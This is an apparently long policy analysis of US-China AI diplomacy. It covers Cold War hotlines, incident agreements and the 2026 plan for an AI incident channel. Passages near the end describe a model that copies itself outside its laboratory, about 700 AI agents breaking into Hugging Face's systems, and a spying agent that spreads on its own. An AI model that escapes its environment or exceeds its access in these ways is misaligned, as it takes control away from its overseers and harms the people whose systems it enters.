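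Some American proposals would justify that suspicion. Amadori and colleagues quote the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on its AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. As under Baruch's plan, the weaker side would accept controls while the stronger side kept its advantage.

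Containment doesn't explain everything Washington does, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. Washington might have wanted the revenue or hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

Both suspicions are probably partly right. Each government seems to want both safer AI and an advantage over the other, and neither has to choose between them until an agreement would require it to give something up.

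### Is the race a story?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the US-China race to superintelligence was largely a narrative, told mostly by Americans. Chinese policy emphasised using AI across the economy, and he found little evidence that Beijing was mobilising to build superintelligence first. The narrative helped American companies argue for government support and against regulation. He also warned that the race could become real if China responded to the narrative. However, Amadori and colleagues quote him as calling a lasting lead plausible.

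One objection is that companies can race without instructions from Beijing. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made artificial general intelligence the company's main goal. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that commercial rivalry is already leading companies to neglect safety. If he is right, the race is dangerous whatever Chinese leaders intend. Aschenbrenner expects China to be a formidable competitor "if and when" the Communist Party mobilises for the race, which implies that the party hadn't yet done so when he wrote.

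The case for calling the race a fiction is weaker now than it was in 2025. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Chinese models had come to American ones. The technological competition is clearly real, but good models don't show that Beijing wants superintelligence to dominate others, which was the claim with the least evidence.

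By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period of the race is when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and that faster, more open development could shorten it. Her argument depends on openness, but a race gives governments reasons to be less open.

### Reading each other's actions

On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the US government issued a rule to keep advanced AI chips from China. It required licences to export them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere would also need a licence to sell large amounts of computing power from such chips to companies based in China. In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before their talks.

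The rule's timing looks like a deliberate signal, though it may not have been. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) says the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, which would suggest the rule was meant for Americans. It also says Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings, which would suggest a bargaining tactic. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that, according to the department, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and ordered its release. That makes it less likely that the rule was only the department's response to criticism. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over chip sales.

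A year earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had suspended a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Beijing has little reason to rely on either the suspension or the relaxation of January 2026 as reassurance, because Washington changes these policies so often.

The Chinese government called the November rule economic coercion and said it went against the two countries' "common understandings", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). A difference in what the two sides mean by "strategic stability", the phrase both adopted in May, helps explain this charge. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Washington means keeping competition manageable enough to reduce risk and make economic deals. Beijing also means keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's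 core interests, above all Taiwan, which the White House's summary of the summit didn't mention. A new chip restriction is compatible with the American meaning but could violate the Chinese one, so each government can believe it is keeping its word when the other believes it has broken it.

The dispute over copied models has similar problems. After Kimi K3's release, Americans accused Chinese companies of *distillation*, training a model on a more capable model's answers. Xiao recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". A Chinese government database then reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

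Even if the accusations of copying are true, they are weak evidence of China's intentions, because a company would want to catch up whether its government was peaceful or aggressive. They are more useful for judging how long an American lead could last, which affects what Washington would gain by racing or lose by pausing.

### Which signals could work for AI

Governments could send several kinds of costly signal about AI:

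| Step | Why a hostile government would avoid it | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the rival about a serious software flaw that AI has found | It would lose a way to break into the rival's systems | Willingness to put shared defence above spying | It could keep other flaws secret |
| Let outside experts test frontier models before release | They might find abilities it wanted to hide | How capable and controllable the models are | Secret military models could stay out of sight |
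| Limit its own AI companies by law, whatever the rival does | It would slow its own progress | Fear of the technology itself | It could exempt military projects |
| Make military AI systems recognisable | It would find surprise attacks harder | Which systems are military | Software is easy to disguise |
| Let inspectors count chips in large data centres | It would find secret training runs harder | How much computing power it has there | Some data centres could remain secret |

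A domestic law is good evidence that a government fears AI but weaker evidence that its aims are peaceful, because a frightened government might still want to dominate others. Chip inspections could reassure a rival about secret projects without showing that either government thinks AI is dangerous.

A state's signals about its AI are also harder to check than the destruction of missiles. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count warheads but not algorithms, and that the same model can help with both scientific research and attacks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, suggest that leading states and companies should agree on standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies might comply to win government contracts, but a state planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to build an unmarked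 system.

Sharing software flaws with a rival may be the best first step. The recipient can confirm that a flaw is real. A government can also end a pause or cancel an export licence, but it can't take back information it has shared. The sender can choose how much to risk. A flaw in an obscure program wouldn't persuade the rival, and one that gave access to the rival's military networks would probably be too valuable to give up. A flaw in software that hospitals or banks in both countries use would be somewhere in between.

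## Hotlines and incident notices from the Cold War onward

Costly signals can take months to plan, but in an emergency a government may have only hours or minutes to find out whether a rival's action was deliberate. Ordinary diplomatic messages are slow because they pass through coding clerks, translators and several layers of officials. A direct line shortens this delay. It also assures the receiver that a message comes from the other government, and it lets a government explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for an attack.

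### Slow messages in 1962

The United States and the Soviet Union had no hotline during the Cuban missile crisis. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that the Americans needed more than 12 hours to process one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving his coded reports to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

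On 27 October, before President John F. Kennedy had answered a fairly conciliatory letter from Khrushchev, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with tougher terms. Kennedy's advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or his colleagues had overruled him. The same day, an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. When he accepted Kennedy's terms on 28 October, he had his reply read out on the radio to save time.

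Slow communication may also have helped a little. Kennedy publicly answered the first letter but not the second, which would have been harder in a rapid exchange. Miller (2020) accepts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that ambiguity can let leaders back down without losing face, but thinks ambiguity is very dangerous when they must decide quickly.

### The 1963 hotline

The idea of a hotline dated from at least 1958, but the two governments agreed on one only after the crisis. The United States proposed it in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April, and the line was working by the end of August 1963. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* quotes the American position that leaders should keep the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

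The hotline carried text, not speech. Teletype messages travelled a 10,000-mile cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as backup, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). Each government wrote in its own language and left translation to the receiver. Embassies delivered the tapes for the encoding machines. At the Pentagon, a technician and an officer fluent in Russian worked eight-hour shifts. Operators tested the line every hour, and the American tests included passages from Shakespeare and a first-aid manual.

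The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists) requires each government to keep its end of the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. But neither leader has to use the link, as *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) points out.

The hotline's first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American surveillance ship, apparently by mistake, US forces rushed to the scene. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they didn't threaten Soviet forces nearby. Two days later, Kosygin used it to warn that unless Israel stopped fighting, there could be a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson then moved a fleet closer to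 Syria.

Leaders have often used the hotline to apply pressure. Miller quotes Henry Kissinger's account of sending a message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter said he used it to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 2016, Barack Obama used it to protest against alleged Russian interference in the American election, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* (2023).

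Speed also has drawbacks. Miller cites research on the 1967 war which found that the leaders' messages moved faster than ordinary diplomacy and so didn't take account of an important meeting between their diplomats. Egilsson, in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their usefulness in a crisis.

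### Agreements on what to report

The hotline left leaders to decide when to write. Later agreements listed events that a government has to report.

| Agreement | What triggers a notice | Who sends it | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing specific | Either leader | Deliver it promptly to its own leader |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | A possible accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or a planned missile launch towards the other country | The government that has the accident, detects the objects or plans the launch | Nothing specific, though it may ask for more information |
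| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Planned activity that could endanger ships or aircraft, or an incident between the two forces | Either side, with naval attachés handling reports of incidents | Discuss incidents at a yearly review |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | An accident that may spread dangerous amounts of radioactive material to another country | The government responsible for the site | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must alert other states |
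| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Events listed in other agreements, such as missile launches and inspections | Duty officers in Washington and Moscow | Keep qualified staff on duty, who in practice translate it and pass it on |

The 1971 agreement also requires a government to try to disarm or destroy any of its weapons involved in an accident. But its text, published by the State Department as *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, requires governments to report accidents and warning signals only if they could create a risk of nuclear war. The government with the problem decides whether it meets that condition, and may not want to reveal it. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s.

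The 1986 convention also followed a government's delay in disclosing an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Under the convention, a government must immediately report the time, place and nature of such an accident, then give its neighbours the information they need to protect people, such as measurements of the release and the weather. Reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary.

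The convention can't force a government to admit to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government reported one. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so even a government that knew it was responsible could have argued that the convention didn't apply.

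### Rules for two navies

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped into each other, and both sides' ships and aircraft made threatening manoeuvres. The Incidents at Sea Agreement forbade simulated attacks and required ships watching the other navy to keep a safe distance. It also called for three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Naval staffs negotiated it in two nine-day sessions, away from publicity, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

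Within two years the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo (2012). Improving relations between the two countries could explain some of the fall, but the rules probably helped too. In 1985, after several of the tensest years of the Cold War, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were still "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

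The yearly reviews also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980, the United States accused Soviet forces of repeatedly breaking the rules around an American ship, the *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the navy was supposed to raise violations at the review, and the Americans went. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, adds that they refused most of the usual entertainment and that their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

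Lehman said in 1983 that some kinds of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans complained, and that the US Navy changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected.

### The risk reduction centers

Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to set up centres where officials could discuss nuclear doctrine and work together during incidents such as nuclear terrorism. The two governments agreed to centres with a narrower role. According to the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centres mainly exchange notices that other agreements require and have no role in managing crises. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for the narrower role, but *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Soviet side insisted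 on keeping to nuclear matters.

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices, including 2,073 in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Staff test the line every two hours.

On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the normal military link with Moscow just as the United States was raising its forces' alert level. The State Department's centre sent a message that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible attack. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases that control Russia's nuclear weapons. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry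 about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The Russian centre, in the defence ministry, would probably have passed it on.

These cases suggest that the centres can prevent a misunderstanding, but not that they have prevented a war. Russia might have understood the American alert without the message, because people around the world were watching the attacks on television.

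### Unanswered calls to China

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials telephoned for hours before they reached anyone senior in Beijing. A hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998, and their defence ministries had signed an agreement on safety at sea the same year. The ministries did not agree on a direct line of their own until 2007.

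On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line. China refused, and its defence ministry said later that the United States hadn't created the right atmosphere for talks.

The two silences probably had different causes. In 2001, Chinese officials may not have had the authority to speak before their leaders had decided what to say. In 2023, China chose to stay silent. Better procedures could help with the first problem but not the second.

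China mainly objects that crisis lines make risky behaviour safer for the other side. In its view, American pilots have less reason to stay away from China's coast if they know that a phone call can calm a crisis after a collision. In a 2023 paper on nuclear risks, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote, China put "crisis prevention over crisis control" and said it was hypocritical to create crises while calling for lower risks.

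The objection has some merit. American forces operate near China much more often than Chinese forces operate near the United States, so making these encounters safer helps the Americans more. The Soviet and American navies followed each other, and both gained from rules. Incidents fell after their agreement, so it didn't obviously make either navy more reckless. But it also let the surveillance continue, and Beijing wants American surveillance near China to stop.

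China has accepted such arrangements with several countries. It has agreed on hotlines with South Korea, Vietnam and Japan. Under agreements from the 1990s, it exchanges military data with Russia and three Central Asian states and accepts inspections near their borders. China and Russia also notify each other of missile launches. Taylor and Bean report a less flattering explanation from American diplomats, that China avoids hotlines to keep its opponents uncertain.

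A U.S. Naval Institute article adds that the United States and China disagree about which waters are international, so they can't agree on what counts as an incident. It also quotes American admiral Samuel Paparo, who believes Chinese crews have orders to be aggressive. If he is right, many encounters aren't accidents, and a channel for explaining accidents wouldn't prevent them.

### What the busy channels have in common

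Governments use a channel more readily if they have agreed in advance what to report. A duty officer can then send a launch notice in a standard format without asking a minister whether sending it would look weak. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think this would matter especially for China, whose officials aren't used to handling routine messages without constant oversight from their superiors.

Permanent staff make it more likely that a notice reaches the people who need it. The American centre runs three shifts a day and must always have a Russian speaker on duty, according to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. Regular messages reveal faults before an emergency and make contact seem normal. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue that the United States and China need "a habit of talking" for their planned AI incident line to work.

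Officials also need some protection from blame. The navies kept their reviews confidential, and according to the Naval Institute article, a Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. A Chinese admiral would find such an admission much harder to make today, when the Pentagon may already have published a video of the encounter. But confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a channel works.

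The naval reviews are the best evidence that a channel's design matters, because they continued during the early 1980s, when the same two governments had suspended their other military contacts. Even so, the United States delayed the 1985 review by six months after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany. Governments may also build well-staffed, busy channels because they already want to talk, in which case copying the design wouldn't make an unwilling government answer.

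### Do these channels lead to arms control?

The missile crisis gave both governments a reason to want both the hotline and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. The hotline came just before the treaty, but that timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other. Thomas Schelling, one of the hotline's main advocates, complained in 1984 that the hotline hadn't led to many further measures for calming crises.

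Later channels mostly grew out of arms control talks or developed alongside them. The 1971 accidents agreement came from working groups within the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Ministers signed the naval agreement at the 1972 summit where their leaders signed the first limits on nuclear missiles. Herbert Okun, one of the naval agreement's negotiators, predicted a deal when he heard that President Richard Nixon was going to Moscow, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". Officials negotiated the 1987 centres in parallel with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The smaller agreements tended to come first because they were easier, so the order doesn't show that they caused the larger ones.

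The United States and China are the clearest example of states with a hotline but no arms control. Their presidents have had the hotline since 1998, yet the two countries have never agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. However, China long had far fewer of these weapons, so it had other reasons to refuse.

Channels make arms control easier to run, because a treaty with inspections and data exchanges needs a reliable way to send thousands of notices. Treaties, in turn, generate much of the channels' traffic. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, officials expected its messages to the American centre to fall below 10% of their 2019 level, according to *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023). Both countries kept their centres staffed and continued to announce missile launches. New START expired in February 2026, and Kommersant's *Как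 американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported six months later that Washington was refusing to discuss arms control under current conditions.

Governments have found it easier to extend a channel to new kinds of incident. In 1973 the two navies added merchant ships to their agreement. The American centre later began handling notices about conventional forces, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. In 2020 it used a European system for cyber notices for the first time, to report the SolarWinds attack.

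## The official talks on AI between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By then, their officials had held only two formal sessions on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York a few days before the announcement.

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one.

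The two governments gave different accounts of the talks. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

Analysts disagree about why the talks stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society thinks generalists ran the meeting and technical expertise was sorely lacking. Neither account quite fits the list of participants that China's foreign ministry published, which included officials from China's science, industry and internet agencies.

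A simpler explanation is that the two governments wanted different things. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China seven months earlier, and Chinese diplomats were unlikely to discuss the dangers of AI without bringing up those controls, no matter how many engineers attended.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva session with this statement. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says it took more than a year to negotiate, so officials must have been working on it before the Geneva session.

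MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought it unwise to let a computer decide on nuclear war, and they negotiated only over when and how to say so. The statement therefore probably changed little about how either country runs its nuclear forces, but later talks could build on a sentence that both governments had publicly endorsed.

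### The gap and the Beijing summit

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years. Trump's team initially showed little interest, but Biden was still in office for the first eight months of that gap, so the change of administration can't explain all of it.

China seemed more willing to talk than Trump. When the two presidents met in October 2025, Xi listed AI, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases as areas where the countries could work together (Fortune, 2025). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for new official talks. Washington became interested that spring, after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do.

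Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to describe the AI talks in public, saying the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Guo spoke of developing AI and improving its governance but didn't mention non-state actors.

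The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted the following week that the United States had issued no similar statement. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* also cites US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying that the two sides hadn't discussed chip export controls. The Asia Society sees the missing American statement as an early sign that Washington was less prepared for the talks than Beijing. The lack of a statement may also just reflect how the Trump administration works, since Bessent had already announced the talks himself.

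Bessent said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to start. In the meantime, the two governments argued about the copying of American AI models. On 8 September, three American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of running "malicious campaigns" to copy American AI, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

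### A first exchange inside the trade talks

On 20 September 2026, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York for the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. AI was one of many items discussed. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one short sentence about AI.

Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the exchange the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries had already met in Geneva to discuss AI, but China's foreign ministry had run that meeting. The Commerce Ministry's wording suggests that Beijing was starting a new process in a different part of its government.

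Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed, that it might meet again in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He didn't explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Chinese scholars had suggested a similar idea before anyone in Washington proposed it publicly. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University both called for ways to communicate about AI incidents.

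### Two announcements on one night

Xi arrived in Washington that week. On the day of the two leaders' main talks, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse of the technology.

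The White House announced the results at 11:29 p.m. on Friday 25 September, in a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*. China's official news agency followed about six hours later with Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The wording differs in small ways:

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | "Super intelligence", or SI, which both leaders had agreed to use | Artificial intelligence, or AI |
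| **Status of the dialogue** | Established | Agreed |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **Next session** | By November | In November |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The most interesting difference is in the names. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could just as well be about hacking tools or chatbots as about machines that escape human control.

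Chinese officials didn't adopt the new word. Two days after the announcement, Beijing praised the dialogue as an "important pathway", and the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) still used "AI". In October, China's foreign ministry still referred to the "China-US AI Dialogue". Perhaps Xi agreed only that Trump could choose his own name for the technology. The word itself is unimportant, but here the White House announced an agreement between both leaders that the Chinese government then didn't carry out.

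American officials also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

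### What Bessent promised and what Shenzhen produced

On 10 November, Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. In May he had spoken of keeping AI models away from non-state actors, and he now said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

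Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that in their opening remarks Xi spoke about keeping relations stable, while Trump spoke about trade, American farmers, Iran and oil shipments. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump later told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimal" meant.

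The understanding on military AI comes from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne quotes two versions of the understanding, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are very different commitments. The first would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences shooting down a missile, which some existing systems can do faster than a person can react. The second would let AI make all of those choices once a commander had ordered the attack. Armed forces could probably comply with the second without changing anything, since people already order major operations. Neither version defines "involved". An officer who approves several hundred targets in a minute is involved, but may not be exercising much judgement.

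No known Chinese text confirms either version. Xi called at the same summit for AI to remain under human control, which fits Bessent's account, but Chinese leaders apply that general principle to all AI, and it is not a promise about military decisions. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. Until Beijing describes the Shenzhen understanding, the Lima statement remains the better-documented commitment, though it covers much less.

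### Whether the November round took place

Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue by the end of November, but public reports don't make clear whether one took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. But an hour-long meeting between two presidents, much of it about trade, is a poor setting for comparing ways to test AI models.

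The two governments also created a Board of Trade in 2026 to agree on tariff cuts. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. No similar announcement is known for the AI dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, and a delay of a few weeks would mean little.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to deal with the planned tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, but mentions no plans for AI. The G20 itself is unlikely to take up AI, since the United States, the summit's host, has asked it not to govern the technology. Any progress on AI in Miami would probably come from the meeting between the two presidents.

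### Trade officials in charge

Bessent leads the AI talks because Trump had already put him in charge of trade negotiations with China, and the AI dialogue grew out of those. The Asia Society notes that the Treasury hasn't traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. He Lifeng has similar responsibilities, covering finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States.

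The people who know most about dangerous AI systems work elsewhere:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the talks** | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng and the Commerce Ministry |
| **Testing frontier models** | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No single agency; several research institutes, including Shanghai AI Lab |
| **Judging AI's use in hacking** | National Security Agency and others | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
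| **Judging nuclear misuse** | Energy Department and its laboratories | Unclear |
| **Clearing public AI services for release** | No agency | Cyberspace Administration |
| **Arms control diplomacy** | State Department | Foreign Ministry |

In both the United States and China, the people who can test an advanced AI model are mostly not the people who can decide what happens to it, which the Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it can't stop a release. China's Foreign Ministry can endorse principles, but it lacks the technical staff and doesn't have the rank to direct the security ministries or the army.

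Suppose Chinese officials told the Treasury that a model in Shanghai had copied itself to computers outside the laboratory. Bessent's staff would need help from outside the Treasury. CAISI would have to judge whether the report was plausible, the National Security Agency would have to look for the copies, and an American company would probably have to say whether its own models could do the same. Similarly, an American warning about a Chinese military system would reach a vice premier who has no authority over the army.

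It is also unclear who the technical experts would talk to. CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that doesn't test models itself. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. According to the Asia Society, American officials have had little serious contact with Chinese AI safety researchers. Those researchers say they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, which many people in Washington interpret as a request for American technology.

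Putting trade officials in charge has advantages. Bessent is close to Trump, and He Lifeng sits on the Communist Party's Politburo, so both can get quick decisions from their leaders. Their teams also meet regularly, while the Geneva format depended on a State Department post that disappeared when Trump took office. Before the talks began, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Cai helps oversee China's internet regulator and security system, so he could have spoken for agencies that He Lifeng can't direct.

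The main drawback is that trade disputes could spread to the AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep AI safety separate from export controls, as does Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours much tougher controls. But the same officials discuss AI incidents and bargain over tariffs, and China's Commerce Ministry is responsible for answering American chip restrictions. If the trade truce collapsed in January, the consultations that include the AI dialogue might stop as well. Beijing has suspended security talks over an unrelated dispute before, when it halted nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over Taiwan.

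### What the incident channel requires

Both governments say they have agreed to create the channel, and Bessent has said that the American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. Little else is public. The September announcements don't specify what would trigger a notice, what form it would take, or which office would staff the line, and they include no duty to answer. On 10 November, Bessent still referred to a channel that the two sides "had agreed to establish", which suggests that it wasn't yet working. The 1963 hotline also took several months to open after both sides had agreed to it, so this delay isn't long.

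What triggers a report will matter most, and Bessent's description of the proposal doesn't specify whose national security counts or who decides. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both companies are American, so Washington could reasonably have decided that there was nothing to report to Beijing. But Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face, and China would have wanted to know whether the agents had tampered with them.

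Some of the most dangerous incidents are also the ones a government would least want to report. After the Beijing summit, Trump said of Chinese cyberattacks, "what they do, we do too". If an American AI agent spying inside a Chinese network began to spread on its own, a prompt warning could help China contain it and stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for the start of a war. But by giving that warning, the United States would admit to spying. China would face the same problem if its own agent spread inside an American network, so both governments might wait and hope that nobody noticed.

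Another gap in the plan is the lack of private-sector involvement, according to Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed. AI companies usually learn of incidents in their own systems before governments do, so a fast line between the two capitals would achieve little if a company took three weeks to tell its own government.

The new channel may also overlap with the military one. If an AI-controlled Chinese drone hit an American ship, officials would have to decide whether to treat the collision as an AI incident or a military one, and either channel might connect them with the wrong people.

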